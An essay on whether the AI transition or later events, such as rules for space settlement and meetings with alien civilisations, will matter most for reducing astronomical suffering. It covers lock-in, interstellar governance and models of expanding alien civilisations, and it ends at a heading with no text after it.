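In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared the present to molten glass that is still easy to shape but may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) counts this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the contentious claims the book relies on. Even if lock-in is feasible, there are several reasons to doubt that everything will be locked in at once.

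There may be no dominant institution. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance will probably pull far ahead, because a small lead in AI could grow very quickly. But if defending territory is much easier than conquering it, several powers with different values could coexist indefinitely. Their relations could then remain unsettled even if each power was perfectly stable at home. The initial shares of territory might become permanent, especially if the powers divide up the stars. The powers might also sign treaties and have AI systems enforce them, provided that each side could inspect the other's systems, but the treaties would settle only some of their conduct.

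Institutions can also be stable and still allow change. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that resists every influence except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, propose that major laws on digital minds and space resources lapse unless governments renew them. They also suggest postponing lock-in, for example by limiting computing power to slow the arrival of AGI and temporarily banning claims to territory in space.

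Someone has to enforce a delay. If governments agree to leave the galaxy unclaimed for a century, they must prevent every company and dissenting state from launching probes in the meantime. Finnveden and colleagues similarly say that some stability may be necessary to rule out bad values permanently. A world that keeps its options open may therefore need many of the same tools as one that closes them, so it matters who controls those tools.

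Competition might continue instead. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes between values locked in by a power that takes over and values selected by decentralised competition. Under continued competition, nobody controls the future, and values spread because they help their holders gain resources. Later decisions might still be settled in advance. If competition favours the same values wherever it starts, the outcome may be as predictable as under a dictator. The result could also be good, since competition sometimes removes suffering. For example, if meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from factory farms, producers would have a commercial reason to switch.

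It also matters *when* lock-in happens. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1% a year, lock-in becomes more likely than not within 700 years, but the chance of it happening during a 30-year AI transition is only about 3%. So someone can be nearly certain that lock-in will occur and still doubt that the AI transition will cause it. If lock-in happened later, that later moment would be a strong candidate for the one that matters most.

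### Values, power and procedures

The AI transition could lock in the values of everyone in power, which people or systems hold power, or the procedures they use to make decisions. How much could still be decided later depends on which of these is locked in.

Locked-in values leave the fewest later choices open. If every powerful actor shares one fixed set of values, how they settle space follows from those values and the facts. New facts could still change what they do. For example, actors committed to preventing suffering might discover in the year 3000 that some of their software suffers and switch it off, while actors who cared only about humans would keep running it. If several powers have different fixed values, the outcome of bargaining remains open, because no single power determines whether they reach a compromise or carry out threats. The outcome of meeting aliens remains open in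 either case, because locking in our values doesn't fix theirs.

Locked-in power leaves more room for later change. A dictator who can't lose office might still change their mind about space or digital minds, or might choose to give up power. MacAskill is not optimistic about this, because he thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic, and they would never have to listen to an opposing argument. All the later moments would be open in principle, but people outside the ruling group could influence them only by persuading that group.

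Of the things that could be locked in, procedures usually leave the most to be decided later. A permanent constitution might require a vote of all citizens, without prescribing how they should vote, before any probe leaves the solar system. It could also set the terms on which our civilisation negotiates with others and leave the content of any deal to the negotiators. But a procedure favours some outcomes before the debate begins if digital minds have no vote, or if a single state can veto any ban on creating them.

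Locked-in procedures or power can also turn into locked-in values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses. If the current majority designs the next generation of voters to agree with it, elections could continue forever without changing anything. A ruler with locked-in power could lock in their values too, by using technology to make their own convictions unshakeable. A constitution meant to keep later decisions open would therefore have to limit how people design their successors and perhaps how they modify themselves.

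### How MacAskill's argument changed

In 2020, MacAskill associated value lock-in with a scenario from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a single AI improves itself over perhaps days or weeks until it can decide the fate of humanity and of all the resources within reach. One of his objections was that outside critics had given the arguments for this scenario little scrutiny.

By 2025 he was working almost entirely on the consequences of AGI, a change he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Since 2017 he had been informally comparing two ways of making predictions: assuming that broad trends will continue, and reasoning from the mechanisms that drive them. He judged that the second had consistently done better, including on the early spread of COVID-19, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

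This partly answers his earlier worry that people can't be trusted to judge the importance of their own time. But he chose the cases himself and kept no formal score, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, mostly don't share his current views. Correctly predicting solar power over a few years is also poor evidence that someone can predict which institutions will last a million years.

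His other reason was better evidence about AI. Models had begun to do well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability that matters most for speeding up AI progress. Investment in AI was also growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This evidence gave him a reason to single out the next five or ten years, a reason that rapid economic growth in general had not given him.

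MacAskill's work at Forethought, a research organisation, also revised the idea of lock-in so that it no longer depends on one AI seizing control within weeks. Long-lived rulers, designed successors, AI-enforced laws and an early division of space could each make some features of the future permanent. He now regards lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that early events have lasting effects that could easily have been different. He expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

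MacAskill's view has changed less than it may seem. In 2020 he rejected the idea that nearly everything about the future gets decided in our lifetimes, and he now defends the view that a substantial part of it may be. If a third of the variance disappears this century, two-thirds is left, but later people may not control all of that, because some of the remaining uncertainty may concern things that no one can influence. The estimate also covers everything that makes a future better or worse, so the share for suffering alone could be quite different.

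### When would a later moment still carry more?

Let L be the probability that the AI transition settles everything. If it doesn't, suppose that some later moment carries k times the influence of the transition, in the sense that k times as much suffering depends on it. Counting the transition's influence as 1, the later moment's expected influence is

(1 − L) × k

so it carries more than the transition if k is greater than 1 / (1 − L). When L is one third, k has to exceed only 1.5. Even when L is 90%, a later moment with 11 times the influence comes out ahead.

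This calculation is too kind to the later moment, because it gives the transition the same influence whether or not it settles everything. If the transition does settle everything, then it also decides whatever the later moment would have decided. It would be more reasonable to give it an influence of 1 + k in that case. Its expected influence is then

(1 − L) × 1 + L × (1 + k) = 1 + Lk

and the later moment carries more only if L is below 50% and k is greater than 1 / (1 − 2L).

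| Probability that the transition settles everything (L) | k must exceed, if the transition's influence is 1 either way | k must exceed, if lock-in adds the later moment's influence to the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| One third | 1.5 | 3 |
| 45% | 1.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | no value is enough |
| 90% | 10 | no value is enough |

The last column implies that if lock-in is more likely than not, the rules for settling space may still matter enormously, but the best time to influence them is probably during the AI transition.

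L may also build up gradually. If the chance of lock-in is 1% each year, the chance that it happens within 40 years is about 33%. In Trammell's model of when to give, MacAskill counts this risk in the discount rate, not in the influentialness of a time. Someone who has already discounted a later moment for the chance of lock-in would count that risk twice by also lowering k.

A single value of L also hides differences between the later moments, so it is better to estimate L separately for each one. For example, an order with fixed values might determine almost everything about how it uses space but have almost no influence over what an alien civilisation does to it.

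Even if k is very high, people today may not be able to affect the later moment. Suppose L is one third and k is 30. On the stricter calculation, the later moment has an expected influence of 20 and the transition has 11. But if an hour of work today is only a hundredth as effective at changing what depends on the later moment as at changing what depends on the transition, that hour is worth 11 units when spent on the transition and 0.2 when spent on the later moment. Work on the later moment would have to be at least 55% as effective as work on the transition to be the better choice.

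## Will the rules for settling space be a later decision, and how much suffering hangs on them?

Settling space is the most obvious event that could matter more than the AI transition, because nearly all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system. About 10 billion galaxies may be within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. Rules made before the first settlers leave could determine which kinds of minds live there and whether anyone protects them. But these rules will be a later decision only if nobody can leave until well after advanced AI arrives.

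### How settlement could multiply suffering

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argues that life on a planet captures very little of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run many orders of magnitude more minds than a biosphere supports. Unless those minds suffered extremely rarely, there would be more suffering in total. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate leaves out happiness, so someone could accept it and still favour settling space.

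Settlers could spread wild animals by making planets more like Earth (terraforming) or by sending microbes to other star systems to evolve (directed panspermia). Tomasik points out that most wild animals die in pain soon after birth, and this could continue on a seeded planet for as long as it stayed habitable. Settlers could also relieve suffering on planets that already have life, through what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik thinks seeding is more likely, because nobody knows whether life on other planets exists or can suffer, environmentalists might want to leave it alone, and a capsule of microbes is much easier to send than a probe that can reform an ecosystem.

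Digital minds could suffer in even larger numbers. Terraforming would take at least thousands of years, and software doesn't need breathable air, so machines would probably do most of the settling. Few planets can support animals, but settlers might be able to turn almost any planet into computers. Tomasik imagines settlers simulating evolution on many worlds to find out what aliens are like, or simulating wars to prepare for real ones. Ordinary working software might also suffer, like the worker robots that Sotala and Gloor describe. Its owners would have much the same motives to increase output as poultry breeders, whose chickens now grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s.

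On Earth, a government could deal with some of this by passing a law and sending inspectors. That would work badly between stars, and Torres (2018) uses distances to show why in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*. A planet 20 light years away is close by galactic standards, but a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and the people who sent it would wait another 20 years to hear that it had arrived. Distance could also attract dangerous settlers. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, warns of "reactionary" colonies, probably founded by extremists who reject Earth's moral standards.

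With enough independent settlements, at least one would almost certainly allow terrible cruelty. If each of 10,000 settlements had a 0.1% chance of allowing torture, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. We would expect only ten such settlements, though, so this alone doesn't make the total suffering large. The total depends on the share of settlements that allow cruelty and the number of minds each one runs. Even a small share could be many settlements, since 0.1% of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is 100 million stars.

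In *Thoughts on space colonisation* (2020), by contrast, Baumann worries mainly about the technological capacity to create large amounts of suffering, and much less about the number of colonies. He compares space to Antarctica, where few people want to live even though they can get there, and he doesn't regard exploration or a few small colonies as s-risks. His focus on capacity seems right for digital minds. A company could run a trillion suffering programs on solar power without sending anything beyond the orbit of Mercury, and a ban on interstellar travel would not help them. But most of the energy for computing on that scale is in space, so the capacity Baumann fears will probably grow along with industry there, whether or not any humans move.

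### Would distant settlements go to war?

Torres expects conflict as well as neglect. As people spread out, natural selection and deliberate changes to bodies and brains would split them into species with different minds, languages and religions. They would find it hard to understand one another, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each species might then arm itself in case its neighbours attacked, and the neighbours might take this as a sign of hostile plans. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, which can lead to war even when everyone has peaceful intentions.

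Within a country, people escape the dilemma by accepting what Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan, a government that can punish violence. Torres argues that no government could respond fast enough across interstellar distances. Deterrence would probably fail too. There might be billions of species, so a victim might not know who had attacked, and some weapons might be so destructive that striking first looked safest.

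The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković rejects most of this in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He objects that Torres treats journeys of very different lengths alike. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, and signals between nearby stars take years or decades, delays comparable to those ancient empires coped with. Only delays of thousands of years or more would isolate settlements in the way Torres describes.

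Ćirković also thinks that interstellar wars would rarely be worthwhile. Defenders could concentrate their forces and, if desperate, destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. He scorns the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy.

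His case against wars of plunder is persuasive, but if nobody can conquer a star system, nobody can rescue its inhabitants either. A ruler who tortured digital minds would be as safe from attack as a peaceful democracy. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, instead expects attackers to gain the advantage eventually, because destructive technology will outgrow every defence. In that case the main danger is war. There would therefore be an s-risk whichever side had the military advantage.

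Ćirković is less convincing when he argues that minds free of natural selection would leave aggression behind. He admits that such minds could still have conflicting goals, and two AI systems that want the same star could fight over it without any territorial instinct. He also suggests that good simulations would make up for miserable ones, which won't reassure anyone who gives priority to preventing suffering.

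His moral objection is that Torres's reasoning would also justify repression on Earth, because people and machines here will become more diverse too. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop settlers from becoming different, but it has less force against a narrow rule, such as a ban on creating minds in order to hurt them, which would leave settlers free to differ in almost every other way.

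### Why a launch is hard to take back

If a law on Earth works badly, a later government can repeal it. A launch of self-copying probes may not offer a second chance, and it might need surprisingly little energy, as Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013. The kinetic energy of a probe with mass m and speed v is

energy = (γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light, γ is about 7.1, so a one-kilogram probe needs about 5.5 × 10^17 joules. That is roughly what the whole world uses in eight hours. Sending one probe to each of 10 billion galaxies would take about nine million years of the world's present energy use, but only about 14 seconds of the Sun's output. If solar farms in space captured 0.1% of that output and turned a tenth of it into motion, they could supply the energy in under two days. These figures leave out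 the cost of slowing down at the other end, which could be considerable.

A single probe could be enough to settle a whole galaxy if it could build copies of itself from local materials. If every probe made one copy in each round, there would be more than 100 billion probes after 37 rounds, so travel time would be the main limit. The first probes would not need to carry living humans. One gram of storage as dense as DNA could hold maps of the connections in about a million human brains.

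Whether anyone can catch a probe depends mostly on its speed. If a pursuer leaves T years later at a speed of u, with u and v as fractions of the speed of light, it catches up at a distance of

T × u × v / (u − v) light years

Suppose a country launches a probe at 10% of the speed of light, and other countries send a pursuer at 90% of the speed of light 30 years later. The pursuer catches up after 3.4 light years, before the probe has reached the nearest star. But if the probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light, even a radio message sent a year later would travel 99 light years before catching up. By then the probe could have passed hundreds of stars, or stopped at one of them and started building.

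This is why Stone doubts that the first interstellar mission will necessarily be the point of no return. A mission launched in the next couple of decades would be slow, and its passengers probably wouldn't hurry on to the next star. People with better technology could catch up with them and invite them to join a common system of government, though this might fail if the settlers had already learned to defend themselves. The more dangerous moment is the first launch of fast probes that can copy themselves, which requires technology nobody has yet.

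### The case for waiting

Peppiatt's book *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that we should hold off from any settlement we can't reverse until we have shown that constraints against suffering work. The argument is that nobody should take an action now if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is effectively irreversible.
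- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can estimate how bad the catastrophe would be.
- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- Waiting would not mean giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that sending microbes to other stars, founding self-sufficient colonies that can expand further, and launching self-copying probes all meet these conditions. The argument doesn't rule out settlement within the solar system, which Peppiatt considers easier to govern.

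The condition about benefits is the most contentious. Bostrom's figure for the lives lost with each second of delay suggests that waiting would be very harmful. But *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) points out that this assumes future populations can avoid catastrophes, including those that cause great suffering, and Peppiatt's main concern is that they might not. The loss from a short delay would also be a small share of the total. Most reachable galaxies are up to 30 billion years' travel away, so waiting 1,000 years would add about one part in 30 million to the longest journeys.

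A harder problem is that waiting preserves the opportunity only if everyone waits. If one country holds back while another launches, the first loses its share of space and prevents little or no suffering. Peppiatt's argument therefore works best as advice to humanity as a whole, which has no single decision-maker. It is also unclear what evidence would show that constraints work. Nobody can test a law that has to hold for a million years on a planet 1,000 light years away. Settlements around Jupiter or Saturn, where signals from Earth take an hour or so to arrive, could test some rules on a small scale, but not what happens once settlers are beyond anyone's reach.

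Stone's standard for governing space is even more demanding. He worries mainly about catastrophes that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation, such as hostile self-copying machines. Even a tiny chance that any one star system causes such a catastrophe adds up to near certainty across millions of systems and billions of years. He thinks the most likely motive for causing one would be a wish to end astronomical suffering. An adequate government would have to travel at least as fast as the settlers, be impossible to overthrow, and know every route to such catastrophes or to astronomical suffering. It would also have to watch for both, be able to stop them, and deal with any alien civilisations that appeared. Stone admits that this comes close to a description of God and sounds authoritarian.

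If safety requires a power that could stop all cruelty in the galaxy, that power is itself an s-risk, because it could also cause cruelty and nobody could resist it. Kovic takes a more moderate position, regarding settlement as humanity's best chance of long-term survival and worthwhile if people work to reduce its risks. He wants rules that are provisional and easy to change, because nobody can foresee what settlers will need.

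Tomasik doubts that anyone could prevent settlement altogether, because the people who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the power, and they will tend to be those who most want to expand. He therefore recommends a bargain in which people who worry about suffering don't oppose expansion, and its supporters agree to safeguards such as not spreading wildlife or running cruel simulations. Unlike a ban, this gives supporters of expansion a reason to cooperate. But the negotiators would have to bind settlers in the distant future, and a promise made today probably can't do that.

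### When will the decision come?

Forecasts of interstellar travel seem to place the decision well after the AI transition. Stone reported in June 2025 that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was for the first interstellar mission to leave in 2248. Forecasters gave it a 25% chance of leaving by 2116 and a 25% chance of leaving after 2500. If they are right, people have a century or more to prepare.

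But AI could bring the date forward a great deal. Once robots and automated factories could build more robots and factories, a shortage of human workers would no longer limit growth. Growing a billionfold takes 30 doublings. If industry doubled every two and a half years, which is plausible given how long companies now take to build a factory, that would be 75 years. If it doubled every six months, it would be 15. Earth couldn't supply enough energy for that much industry, so industry would have to move into space long before it had grown a billionfold.

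In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects this to create a strong incentive to grab resources within the solar system. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could capture sunlight and minerals that nobody owns yet, then outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Russia set a precedent on a smaller scale when it expanded its territory about 50-fold between the mid-16th century and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. It is still powerful today largely because of that land.

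Governments and companies may therefore decide who controls the Sun's energy before they decide whether to launch interstellar probes. The first decision may come within a few decades of the arrival of human-level AI, and perhaps much sooner, while the second could wait, since nothing forces anyone to launch probes. But whoever won control of the solar system would also control the energy and factories needed for a launch, and would probably decide whether one took place.

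A race would also be a bad time to set rules about suffering, because a country that gave digital workers the right to refuse a task would fear falling behind one that didn't.

### Space law in late 2026

The main law is still the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, but it has no clear rule on whether a company may keep and sell what it extracts there. MacAskill observes that the treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources than the Moon. The United States is very permissive towards private extraction. It and many other countries have signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles which hold that extracting resources doesn't in itself amount to claiming territory.

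United Nations work on space has concentrated on nearer problems and doesn't yet cover interstellar travel. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs arranged a *Conference on the Commercial Lunar Landscape and Policy Needs* (2025) in Vienna, and the UN's space committee has an action team for consultation on lunar activities. Diplomats have also discussed holding a major UN space conference in 2027. Kovic complained in 2021 that space governance had made almost no progress in decades.

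Computing may become an important use of space before mining does. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to test AI chips on satellites, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight. No space treaty regulates what kinds of minds may run on such chips. If digital minds can suffer, a data centre in orbit could matter more for s-risks than a town on Mars.

### Could governments agree to wait?

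MacAskill lists several ways to keep the decision open, though he stresses that he hasn't vetted them deeply. Countries could ban certain uses of space resources or require international approval for them. They could also agree now on restrictions that begin only after a trigger. The trigger could be the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's, or the start of an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress. A new treaty or national law could include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything found there. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little opposition now, because hardly anyone expects to need it.

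The renewal clauses he and Assadi propose can also help persuade reluctant countries to join. Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Countries started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later.

The effect of an expiry date, however, depends on whether it ends a permission or a ban. When a permit to mine asteroids expires, miners have to stop and reapply, but when a ban on interstellar probes expires, anyone may launch. A single country that wants to launch can therefore end the ban by refusing to renew it. A ban meant to give countries time to decide should stay in force until they agree on a replacement, even if this makes them less willing to sign it.

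Enforcement is the main objection. MacAskill discusses it in connection with slowing AI, but the logic is the same for space. Each country might prefer that everyone waits, and yet be tempted to break the agreement and get ahead. He replies that spying would soon expose a cheat, and that countries deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. How well this works depends on the size of the prize. Suppose each of two countries gets 3 units of benefit per year while both wait and 1 unit while both race. A country that breaks the agreement gets a one-off prize of V in that year, and both race ever after. If each country values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's, waiting is better as long as

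d ≥ (V − 3) / (V − 1)

For a prize of 5, d needs to be only 0.5, so even fairly impatient governments would keep the agreement, but for a prize of 100 it has to be about 0.98. If the prize is most of the solar system and the winner becomes too strong to punish, repeated dealings do little to stop a government from breaking the agreement.

Early detection would change this calculation by making the prize harder to win. Nobody could secretly build solar farms big enough to power billions of probes, and rivals would have years to object or interfere. A programme that launched one small probe would be much harder to spot. An agreement could therefore probably delay a race for the Sun's energy as long as no country was far ahead, but it might not stop a determined group from launching one self-copying probe.

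Waiting also helps only if people make better decisions later. Tomasik is sceptical of the argument that we should keep our options open because our successors will know more. He thinks that if future people discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most of them would want to use it to create more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. A 100-year pause would do little for digital minds if nobody used it to find out which of them can suffer.

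### How settlement meets the three conditions

The outcome is open today but may not stay open until the AI transition is over. L, the probability that the transition settles the matter, is likely to be above one half for the question of who controls the solar system's resources. On the stricter calculation, the best time to influence that question is therefore during the transition, however much is at stake. Rules for interstellar launches are more likely to stay open, but mostly if someone prevents an early launch or growth is much slower than MacAskill expects. If a civilisation still has this choice in 2500, it will probably be because people protected it during the transition.

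A great deal of suffering could depend on the rules, especially those on whether settlers may create minds that suffer and whether anyone can inspect the computations settlers run. Which of two countries owns an asteroid matters relatively little if both would treat digital minds the same way. Rules on creating minds and inspecting computations would be valuable even if nobody left the solar system. Interstellar settlement makes them more important because it involves many more stars, most of them beyond any inspector's reach.

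People today can affect the rules to some extent. Few experts work on space law, and the next major agreement could last a long time, as the 1967 treaty has. But that treaty has never had to restrain a country that could gain a billion times as much energy by breaking it. New rules could also do harm, because a restriction that only careful countries obey would leave more of space to careless ones, so universal rules with inspections are a better goal than restraint by a few countries. This risk also favours measures that would still be useful if the agreement collapsed, such as research into which digital minds can suffer.

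Such work is easier to justify because the rules may come into use within decades, so someone drafting them now need not predict the politics of a distant century. Governments would also give up little now by agreeing to require international consent before anyone sends a self-copying probe out of the solar system, because none of them knows how to build one.

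## Would meeting an alien civilisation be a decision point?

A civilisation that sends probes to other galaxies may find another civilisation already there. The likelihood of this also affects whether our own time is special. In a 2015 talk that MacAskill quotes, Parfit repeated that we live at the most critical part of human history. He added that it may also be the most critical part of the history of the universe if the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings, which he thought fairly likely. In that case, only we could start a galaxy-wide civilisation, and nobody would replace us if we destroyed ourselves.

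If other civilisations would settle the same galaxies anyway, human extinction would change who lives there but wouldn't leave them empty. Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, goes further, arguing that if we discovered alien life that matters morally, humanity's future would become a vanishingly small part of what matters, and concern for the far future could no longer guide our decisions. This seems too strong. Aliens who can never reach us make our share of the universe's suffering smaller, but they don't change how much suffering we can cause or prevent. They matter to our decisions mainly if their territory would meet ours, or if thinking about them changes what we do.

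### When would expanding civilisations meet?

An expansionist civilisation is one that spreads across many star systems or galaxies, visibly or not. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models a visible kind called "grabby". These civilisations expand at a steady speed, noticeably change the regions they control, and last until another one displaces them.

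Astronomers have never seen one, so the evidence for them is indirect. It starts from the idea that life has to pass through several "hard steps" to reach our level, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is then proportional to

T^n

If advanced life takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing it. Some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear on their planets in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

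Humans therefore seem to have arrived surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues suggest this is because expansionist civilisations will soon fill the universe, and a species like ours can arise only before they do.

Hanson and colleagues estimate each of their model's three parameters from something we can observe. The first is the power n. If several hard steps all happen within a limited period, they should be about evenly spaced, however difficult each one is. Earth's period is about 5.4 billion years. Life took roughly 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and regard 3 to 12 as plausible.

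The second parameter sets how often expansionist civilisations arise. Its value is estimated by treating our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin.

The third is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky. If a civilisation starts expanding a billion light years away, its light reaches us after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At half the speed of light, its settlers arrive after two billion years, so we could watch them coming for a billion years. At 90% of the speed of light, we could watch them for about 110 million years. Slow civilisations should therefore be visible to many species like ours, as patches of sky much larger than the full Moon. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

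With these estimates, expansionist civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues give more detailed results for two combinations of power and speed:

| Power n and speed of expansion | 1% chance of a meeting within | 25% chance within | 75% chance within |
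|---|---|---|---|
| 6, at half the speed of light | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| 12, at three-quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

These times assume that our descendants expand too. If they stayed at home, the other civilisation would take at least twice as long to reach them.

Like MacAskill's prior, the second estimate treats us as a typical sample. Our early arrival also stops being puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, when it might arise in other ways, such as on ocean-covered worlds. The model also makes no assumption about what happens when two civilisations meet. They might fight or keep a peaceful border, and the amount of suffering would depend mostly on which they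 did.

### Might we be alone, or already have company?

We may never meet an alien civilisation, according to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where civilisations could arise and the lack of any sign of them. The conflict appears when people multiply their best guesses about how often planets form, life begins and intelligence evolves, even though some of these guesses could be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues take this uncertainty into account and find a substantial chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe.

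Suppose, for example, that it is equally likely that a typical galaxy contains 1,000 civilisations or that only one galaxy in a million contains any. The expected number per galaxy is then about 500, yet there is about a 50% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way.

This is compatible with much of Hanson's model, which has roughly one expansionist civilisation per million galaxies. On both views, we are unlikely to have neighbours in our own galaxy. But if the observable universe is otherwise empty, which is Sandberg and colleagues' more extreme possibility, our descendants will never meet a rival at the edge of their territory.

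Other writers doubt that an empty-looking sky is empty. Kent (2011) suggests in *Too Damned Quiet?* that species that advertise themselves might tend to get wiped out, or that intelligent species might keep quiet because they fear this. Vinding (2024) proposes in *Silent cosmic rulers* that there could be "quiet expansionist aliens", who spread as far as Hanson's but don't visibly change the regions they control or immediately prevent life from arising there. They might stay hidden because they want to learn how new civilisations develop without influencing them.

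Such aliens could already be nearby. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Vinding (2023) examines three reasons for being more than 99.99% sure that they are not: that their presence is extremely unlikely to begin with, that the journey is technologically impossible, and that we would have noticed them. He finds some merit in each but thinks people often overstate them.

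That is a reasonable objection to extreme confidence, though a chance somewhat above 0.01% is still small. An explanation of the silence also has to apply to almost every civilisation. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the other 1% would still be enough to create the paradox. Vinding's idea partly avoids this problem, because one quiet civilisation that controlled a large region could keep everyone else in it quiet too. But the idea is hard to test, since aliens who wanted to stay hidden would leave the sky looking much as it does.

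### A signal or probe that arrives soon

The earliest possible encounter would be with a message or a machine, perhaps within decades. A message from our own galaxy looks unlikely given calculations by Hanson and colleagues, who assume that expansionist civilisations begin as quiet ones. There would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every expansionist one before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation at any time in the Milky Way's past. The ratio would have to exceed 10 million to one before we should expect one that is active now, even if each quiet civilisation lasted a million years.

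If that many civilisations never expand, we probably won't either. A signal from the Milky Way would be partly good news about s-risks, because it would be evidence that civilisations like ours hardly ever spread far enough to cause astronomical suffering.

If a signal arrived, people could choose whether to answer, at least at first. A reply could attract a hostile civilisation, or a helpful one that already knew how to prevent suffering in digital minds. But a reply to a star 500 light years away would take 500 years to arrive, by which time the AI transition would probably be long over. The original signal could matter sooner if it contained a lot of information, such as instructions for building an AI system. A country or company that decoded it first might use it before anyone knew whether it was safe. Cowing (2026), in *Beyond The Beacon*, reports on a study of competition between states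 and companies after a discovery of this kind.

Researchers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have had voluntary rules for handling a discovery since 1989. The current version is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, describe how their task group revised it and give the September 2025 draft. Discoverers should first check the evidence, ideally with other organisations and different instruments. Once they are confident, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Nobody should reply until the UN and other broadly representative bodies have discussed whether to reply and what to say. Curl (2026), in *Scientists Unveil New Rules for Announcing Alien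 Contact*, reported in June that the adopted version keeps the ban on replies and the duty to inform the UN.

The rules have large gaps. The draft left the procedure for international consultations to a separate agreement, and Garrett and colleagues listed that procedure among the work still to do. A footnote excluded messages that people send before detecting an alien civilisation, so the draft would not have stopped someone from broadcasting to a nearby star. The rules are also guidance for researchers and can't bind a government or company that detects a signal itself.

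The International Academy of Astronautics calls the update the first major overhaul in over 15 years and says it involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft but received only 30 responses. According to Space Connect, the Academy will also set up a permanent committee on what to do after a detection, with experts in social science, law and ethics, and hopes to lodge the rules with the UN.

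Rules on replying to alien signals meet the third condition better than almost anything else people could do about alien civilisations, because a small group can write them now and they could apply to the first signal. They meet the second condition less well, because a signal is unlikely to arrive soon and an aggressive civilisation with good telescopes might find Earth whether or not anyone replied.

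In *From AI to distant probes*, Vinding (2024) imagines advanced AI systems sending probes from Earth to study life around other stars. The probes would take a special interest in civilisations approaching their own level of technology, because these might become rivals. Vinding then supposes that another civilisation's probes are watching us. If so, they would probably watch us most closely during the AI transition, and the encounter would be part of that transition. The probes' owners might be millions of years ahead of us, so the outcome would depend mostly on what they wanted. Our best chance of influencing them might be to build AI systems that didn't look like a threat.

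### When two expanding civilisations meet

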